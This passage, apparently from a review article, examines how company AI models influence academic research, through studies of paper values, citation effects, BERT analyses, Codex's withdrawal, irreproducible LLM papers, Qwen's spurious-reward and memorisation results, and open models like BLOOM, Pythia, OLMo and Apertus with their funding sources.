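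Birhane and colleagues found that performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 percent of the papers they studied. Efficiency appeared in 84 percent, but needing few resources appeared in only 15 percent, and Birhane and colleagues argue that efficiency in these papers usually meant being able to build something bigger. They also found that 68 percent of the papers didn't mention any need in society, and 98 percent didn't mention possible harms.

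The share of papers with a company author or company funding rose from 45 percent in 2008–2009 to 79 percent in 2018–2019. Birhane's group think the values expressed in the papers fit the interests of large technology companies. But they didn't report whether those values changed between the two periods, or whether they differed between company and university papers. Machine-learning researchers may have cared just as much about performance in 2008, when most of these papers had no company ties.

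The group published its annotations, so others could make both comparisons. The second would be difficult for 2018–2019 because, if the sample is split about evenly, only around ten papers from those years had no company tie. The sample also consists of highly cited papers, so it is evidence of what the field rewards but not of what the average researcher values.

### Inferring causes from publication records

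*A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2023) investigates what makes NLP topics change. It concludes that tasks (such as translation) and methods are the main drivers, followed by datasets. It finds that metrics, the formulas for scoring systems, matter very little.

Pramanick and colleagues defined three variables that describe how research topics develop, then applied causal discovery, a family of statistical techniques used to look for cause and effect in data that don't come from experiments. For example, if changes in a task tend to follow the introduction of new methods, and other measured factors don't explain the link, researchers may infer that methods influence the task.

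Such inferences depend on how complete the list of factors is. Cheaper graphics processors, for example, could lead to both new methods and bigger datasets. If the list left out processor prices, many causal discovery algorithms would wrongly link the methods to the datasets. The four kinds of driver also don't distinguish companies from universities. If BERT changed how people studied question answering, the analysis would attribute the change to a method, regardless of who released BERT.

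The low ranking of metrics doesn't contradict researchers' complaints about benchmarks, because thousands of different benchmarks can use the same metric, such as accuracy.

### The same researcher in two jobs

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison, covering 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for the rest. But companies hire successful researchers, which could explain the gap.

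Yue compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year with different teams. The sample has 77,847 entries, one for each paper by each of these researchers. Yue measured company involvement as the average share of company affiliations among a paper's authors, from 0 to 1. The comparison also adjusted for the university and the co-authors' experience.

Moving from no company involvement to full involvement was associated with 12 to 44 percent more citations, depending on the statistical model. Most of the original gap therefore came from who the researchers were. A paper's chance of being in the top 5 percent was 54 percent higher, and the citation advantage was larger at companies that published more AI research. Yue takes this as a sign that companies' computing power, data and staff help.

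Papers with and without company involvement also differed in subject. The table shows how much full company involvement changed the chance that a paper had each subject label.

| Subject label | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Computer science | +6.8 |
| Engineering | +1.7 |
| Arts and humanities | +1.0 |
| Physics | −0.7 |
| Biochemistry | −2.3 |
| Medicine | −2.6 |

The increase in arts and humanities reflects NLP research, because the database files many NLP conferences there. Full company involvement roughly halved a paper's chance of being labeled medicine, a bigger drop than it looks because only about 5 percent of the papers had that label. However, the labels are based on the journal or conference rather than the paper, so a medical project presented at a computer science conference may not count as medicine.

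Comparing papers by the same person removes differences between researchers, but the researcher still decides which ideas to take to which team. One of Yue's examples is Joelle Pineau, who worked at McGill University and Facebook. In 2018, her papers with university colleagues included one on cancer treatment in mice and one on a smart wheelchair, while she wrote one with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

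Yue argues that the extra citations are unlikely to come from researchers saving their best ideas for companies. Researchers would do this mainly if a company's resources made those ideas more valuable, which would itself be a benefit of working there. The citation advantage also fell only slightly, from 12.5 to 10.8 percent, among papers whose authors had worked together before. Yue expects these teams' ideas to come more from earlier joint work than from a search for suitable partners.

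That argument is much weaker for subjects than for citations. Suppose a professor would write six computing papers and four medical papers a year with or without a company job. If the professor writes most of the computing papers with the company team and all the medical ones with the university team, Yue's comparison will show a large difference in subject even though the professor's agenda hasn't changed. To detect a change, a study would have to compare everything the professor wrote before and after taking the company job, and do the same over that period for similar professors who never took one.

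Yue calls the citation result a conditional correlation, not an estimate of companies' causal effect. The measure of company involvement also doesn't account for whether a paper used a company's model.

### Comparing subfields before and after a release

A better test of whether a model steers research would compare subfields that its release affected strongly with subfields that it hardly affected. If research questions changed much more in the first group than in the second after the release, the release is a plausible cause. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

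As an invented example, suppose a company releases a closed model that answers written questions better than any other but can't process sound. Question-answering researchers soon treat it as the standard, while speech researchers keep using models they can download. If closed models steer people away from studying how systems work inside, such studies should become rarer in question answering than we would expect from the trend in speech research. The figures in this table are made up.

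| Share of papers that study models' internal workings (invented) | Two years before | Year of release | Two years after | Change since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (more exposed) | 32% | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Recorded speech (less exposed) | 30% | 28% | 25% | −3 points |

The 3-point fall in speech research is an estimate of what would have happened in question answering without the release. The estimated effect of the release is therefore −12 − (−3) = −9 percentage points.

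The earlier figures are included because the method assumes that the two subfields would have moved in parallel without the release. In this example, both shares fell by 2 points in the two years before it. If the share in question answering had instead started at 42 percent, it would have fallen by 12 points over those two years, and the later drop would just continue that trend.

A real study would need to cover many subfields, since something other than the release might have affected question answering at the same time. It should follow the same researchers throughout, so that an influx of newcomers isn't mistaken for researchers changing topics. The people who classify the papers should not see the models' names, or they may mistake a switch from BERT to GPT for a new research question. Researchers who move from question answering to speech could also distort the result. If they continued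 to study models' internal workings, they would raise the share of such work in speech, the comparison group, and make the release seem more harmful than it was.

Even a convincing result would show only that the release mattered. To find out whether secrecy was the reason, researchers would need to repeat the comparison for an equally good model that anyone could download.

Nobody seems to have run this test for BERT, GPT-3 or ChatGPT, although such a study would be easy to miss in so large a literature. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) has the closest recent design. It compares how the novelty of abstracts changed after 2022 for authors at institutions in different language settings. Both groups got ChatGPT at the same time, the data don't show who used it, and an article from 2023 may have been finished before ChatGPT existed. For these reasons, the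 paper doesn't present its estimate as the effect of using a language model. It also measures how original the articles were, not which topics their authors chose.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) also treats the release of ChatGPT as a turning point. It measures vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure in 638,937 preprints in AI, biology, statistics and medicine. Researchers who use ChatGPT to polish their English could change their writing in all these ways without changing what they study.

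Much of the data for the missing test already exists. Dong and colleagues have published the names of the models used in tens of thousands of NLP papers, and the ACL Anthology lists each paper's authors and date. The hardest remaining step is probably labeling each paper's research question independently of the model it used.

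## Case studies of company models and public alternatives

Nobody seems to have compared subfields before and after a model's release, so some of the best evidence on whether company models steer research comes from individual cases. A well-documented case can show how a model changed particular pieces of research, but not how often this happens.

### BERT and the studies of how it works

Google released BERT in 2018. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviews more than 150 studies of how the model works.

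The simplest experiments hid a word and checked which words BERT predicted in its place. For example, BERT ranked "to tip a waiter" as more likely than "to tip a chef", and ranked "to tip a robin" last. Other researchers trained a small classifier to predict grammatical labels from BERT's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeded, those numbers probably contained the grammatical information, although BERT might not use it. A third group studied attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each word affects the processing of the others.

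These studies found a lot of information about sentence structure, mostly in BERT's middle layers. But in one experiment, BERT's predictions stayed the same even when the researcher shuffled the words or removed the subject of the sentence. In another, its predictions reflected that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Some of BERT's attention heads were also unnecessary. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), by a team that included all three authors of the review, reports that switching some of them off improved scores by up to 3.2 percentage points.

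Researchers needed BERT's weights to inspect its attention heads or switch them off, but most of their questions also applied to other models. They were asking some of the same questions about OpenAI's GPT-2.

Google's design choices in BERT influenced what people studied, but only in small technical ways. For example, many of BERT's attention heads pay most attention to a marker that its input format puts between sentences. Several groups tried to work out why, a question that would not arise in a network without the marker.

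The cost of pretraining seems to have had a larger effect. Rogers and colleagues say so many people analysed the finished BERT model because its size made it hard to experiment with pretraining. They also say that even the exact contribution of pretraining needed more investigation. This is good evidence that cost limited the experiments researchers could run, but not that Google limited them.

### Codex and other models that companies withdrew

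Codex was a family of OpenAI models for writing code. Researchers also used its strongest version, code-davinci-002, for ordinary language tasks, partly because OpenAI offered it free during a trial period. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access on 23 March. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available to them through a special access programme.

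Three days' notice was unusually short. According to the retirement dates that Dong and colleagues collected, OpenAI gave six months' notice for text-davinci-003 and almost three years' notice for the first version of GPT-4. OpenAI gave three months' notice for o1-preview, which s1 outscored in competition mathematics. It shut down o1-preview in July 2025, so by the time Muennighoff and colleagues presented s1 at EMNLP that November, nobody could retest o1-preview to check the comparison.

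The Codex case shows that a company can interrupt research without meaning to, and that it may reverse its decision when researchers complain. It doesn't show that anyone changed research topic, since a group that lost access could have repeated its experiments on another model. There seems to be no record of how many groups did this and how many gave up.

The evidence is better on what happens when someone later tries to repeat such work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), by Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, examined papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences.

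| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ran experiments with large language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete code and data | 18 |
| Could actually be run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

This result is weaker than Dong and colleagues' summary suggests, because only 69 of the 85 papers used OpenAI models and Angermeir and colleagues could run just five.

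Most of the failures came from problems with the papers' code, data or software, not from OpenAI. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Of the 18 that looked complete, six were missing files, six had problems with software versions, five had faulty code and five were affected by retired models. Some papers had more than one problem.

One of those five papers proposed a way to improve summaries of computer code by adding extra information to the prompt, and most of its experiments used code-davinci-002. Angermeir's group could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5, and the original paper didn't specify which version. With the version they chose, the method still beat the baseline slightly for Java but did worse for Python and PHP.

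The largest gap was in a paper on translating programs between languages, which had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs successfully. Angermeir's group ran the experiment 15 times, at about $30 a run, and never got above 56 percent. This paper hadn't named the exact version of GPT-4 either, so the gap could come from using a different version, a change OpenAI made to the model, or another difference in the set-up.

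The reruns have the same weakness as the original papers. Four of the five used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI has since scheduled for retirement, so those four may already be impossible to repeat.

The group left out papers that used only other developers' models, so it did not compare its results with those for open-weight models. Papers based on Llama might have had just as many missing files and software problems, but they would have avoided the problem of retired models if somebody had kept a copy of the weights.

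### Qwen and the random rewards

Alibaba's Qwen models are a better test of whether a popular model can mislead a field. In 2025, many researchers used reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics. In this method, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results and assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

A common method, GRPO, scores each answer against the others in its group:

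advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is correct. The correct one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

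If a coin toss decides the rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the model should learn nothing useful. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several other poor rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
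|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters as much gain as correct ones. The same rewards usually did little for Meta's Llama or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo improved substantially only with correct rewards.

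This mattered because Qwen had become what Shao and colleagues call the "de facto choice" for such research. They list ten recent papers whose conclusions rested mainly on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers for training. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on other model families. Researchers who tested only Qwen could easily have thought their method improved training for language models in general.

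### Why random rewards worked

Shao's group first noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65 percent of its answers contained code, and these were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After training with poor rewards, about 90 percent or more of its answers contained code.

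Greater use of code can't be the whole explanation. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the total score would have risen from 49.4 to only 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points and about half of what random rewards achieved. The answers that used code must also have become more accurate, or the other answers must have improved a great deal.

The first version of the paper left explaining the effect to future work. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule that limits how much training can change a word's probability in one round. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the rule applies. A word at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The rule therefore restricts less likely words more than those the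 model already favours, so random rewards could strengthen an existing habit, such as writing code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. They think random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They report similar gains in Llama and QwQ, and conclude that the gains aren't limited to Qwen. But Alibaba's Qwen team also made QwQ, so only the Llama result is good evidence for this. One of the paper's authors works at Alibaba.

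Another explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, while Llama completed 3.8 percent. On problems released after Qwen, both scored zero. Qwen's training data therefore probably included many MATH-500 problems, and random rewards probably helped it recall the answers.

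To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. This is strong evidence that memorisation inflated the MATH-500 results. It doesn't rule out other causes, since long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems, and the same habits may not help with both.

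The starting score may also have been too low. Shao's group reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the question raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Wu's group found that Qwen did much better without its official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to this higher level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with a better prompt, since changing the prompt requires no training. By that standard, some of the improvement in the table does not reflect better mathematical ability.

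### An experiment that needed OLMo

OLMo 2's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two of them to see when the model starts to benefit from random rewards. The first came from the end of pretraining, which used mostly web pages. The second came from shortly after the start of mid-training, when the developers switched to a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text.

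Each checkpoint produced a set of answers to computer-generated arithmetic problems. The group assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times for each combination. Any difference between the checkpoints after training on the same set therefore had to come from the checkpoints themselves.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
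|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets. This is a problem for Chen's explanation, because exactly the same wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both checkpoints. It is also a problem for the idea that memorised test questions explain everything, since the arithmetic problems were new. Mao and colleagues think mid-training gives the model abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, and that even random training can sometimes bring them out.

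The averages are a better guide than the best scores. In the second row, one run ended at 80 percent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained little or got worse. Results vary so much between runs that running each model only once could easily give the wrong impression, which might partly explain why earlier papers disagreed.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, still treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. There may also be more than one cause. Memorisation seems to explain much of Qwen's result on MATH-500, while Mao's results suggest that random rewards can have some effect without memorisation.

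Whatever the cause, the Qwen case shows that dependence on one model can lead researchers to conclusions that don't hold for other models. It may also have influenced what they chose to study, because methods that needed almost no correct answers looked more promising than they were. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers took up such methods because of the Qwen results.

A university model with the same popularity and training data could have misled people in the same way. Because anyone could download Qwen's weights, researchers found the issue within months. But Alibaba hadn't published the training data, so Wu's group had to rely on indirect evidence from half-finished problems instead of searching the data.

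### BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo and Apertus

Four well-known projects have tried to give researchers more than the weights.

| Model | First release | Developer | Largest version | Main source of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | BigScience, a volunteer collaboration organised by Hugging Face | 176 billion parameters | French public supercomputer |
| Pythia | 2023 | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | 12 billion | Stability AI, a company |
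| OLMo | 2024 | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | 32 billion | The institute, a Finnish public supercomputer and company partners |
| Apertus | 2025 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 70 billion | Swiss public supercomputer |

More than a thousand researchers helped build BLOOM, a language model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French government contributed computing time worth about €3 million. The project kept detailed records, which allowed researchers to estimate that training caused about 50 tonnes of carbon emissions, including those from making the equipment. To make the same estimate for GPT-3, outsiders would have had to guess much of the information.

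EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for research on how models learn. It trained them in eight sizes on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each model. Researchers can look up what a model had read by a given point and test what it had learned. EleutherAI found that a passage's position in the training order made little difference to whether the model memorised it. It also repeated the last part of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the model's gender bias on some tests.

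OLMo is open to a similar extent, and Mao's group needed its checkpoints to compare two stages of the same training run.

Apertus covers more than a thousand languages. Its developers excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even if the text had been collected before the request. Other researchers can use Apertus to study how much performance a model loses when its developers respect such requests, although a good answer would need a second model trained on the excluded pages too.

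These projects show that some questions became much easier to study once somebody released more than the weights, but they don't show that many researchers had been waiting to study them. Usage figures would help settle that, but exact counts are hard to find. Dong and colleagues don't report separate totals for the four families, though they name Pythia and Llama among the most-used families of models with 1 billion parameters, a size that appears in 1,274 NLP papers.

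In Dunivin's figures for science as a whole, the less popular open-weight families together accounted for 7.0 percent of the 2026 papers that used a single model family. BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo and Apertus are among those families, so their combined share can't have been higher than that, though it may be higher in studies of model training.

### What a university can afford to train

A university may be able to train a small model without help from a company or a government. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what hardware they had, then measured how long it would take to train known models on it. EleutherAI had trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal's group found that four GPUs could train it in 18 days with better settings, which reduces the computing from 192 GPU-days to 72.

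Larger models take far more computing to train. As a rule of thumb, the amount is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The table applies this rule to two larger models, assuming that the same four GPUs would work just as efficiently.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computing compared with Pythia | Time on four GPUs |
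|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B version | 1 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 18 days |
| OLMo 2, 7B version, pretraining only | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 91 times | 4.5 years |
| Apertus, 70B version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 3,500 times | about 170 years |

The last row is only an illustration, since Apertus wouldn't fit in the memory of four GPUs while training. The table still shows that an ordinary group can now run some of the pretraining experiments that were missing from the BERT literature, such as training two small models on different texts. But the group can't check by itself whether the results hold for models of the size most researchers use. They may not always hold, since Shao's group found that smaller Qwen models benefited less from random rewards.

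### Chips, data and donations

All four alternatives relied on companies for their processors, which came from Nvidia or its competitor AMD. BLOOM's training software combined code from Nvidia and Microsoft, and Hugging Face employees coordinated the project. Pythia depended on computing donated by a single company, Stability AI.

Data can create dependence too. The Allen Institute for AI turned OLMo 2 into a chatbot using example conversations partly written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the chatbot's behaviour therefore comes from a closed model, although Mao's group studied a version from before this step.

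A chipmaker can make the next model unaffordable by raising its prices, and a donor can decline to pay for it. Neither can withdraw a model people have already downloaded or hide data the developers have published. A researcher using Pythia therefore depends much less on company decisions than one using GPT-4, even though both models ran on company hardware.

Public funding for open models has grown, but it often comes with company partners. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million, slightly more than the government's. Nvidia has good reason to support such work because it benefits when more people train models, but a project that gets half its support from Nvidia is poorly placed to study alternatives to Nvidia's products.

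The European project OpenEuroLLM, announced in February 2025, has a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from a European Union programme. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres share it, and one of the project's two leaders came from a company that AMD owns. The whole budget is well below ITIF's figure of $100 million for the computing cost of one competitive model, though the project can also apply for time on public supercomputers. In Switzerland, the federal institutes of technology set aside 20 million francs for the research initiative behind Apertus, in addition to time on the national supercomputer.
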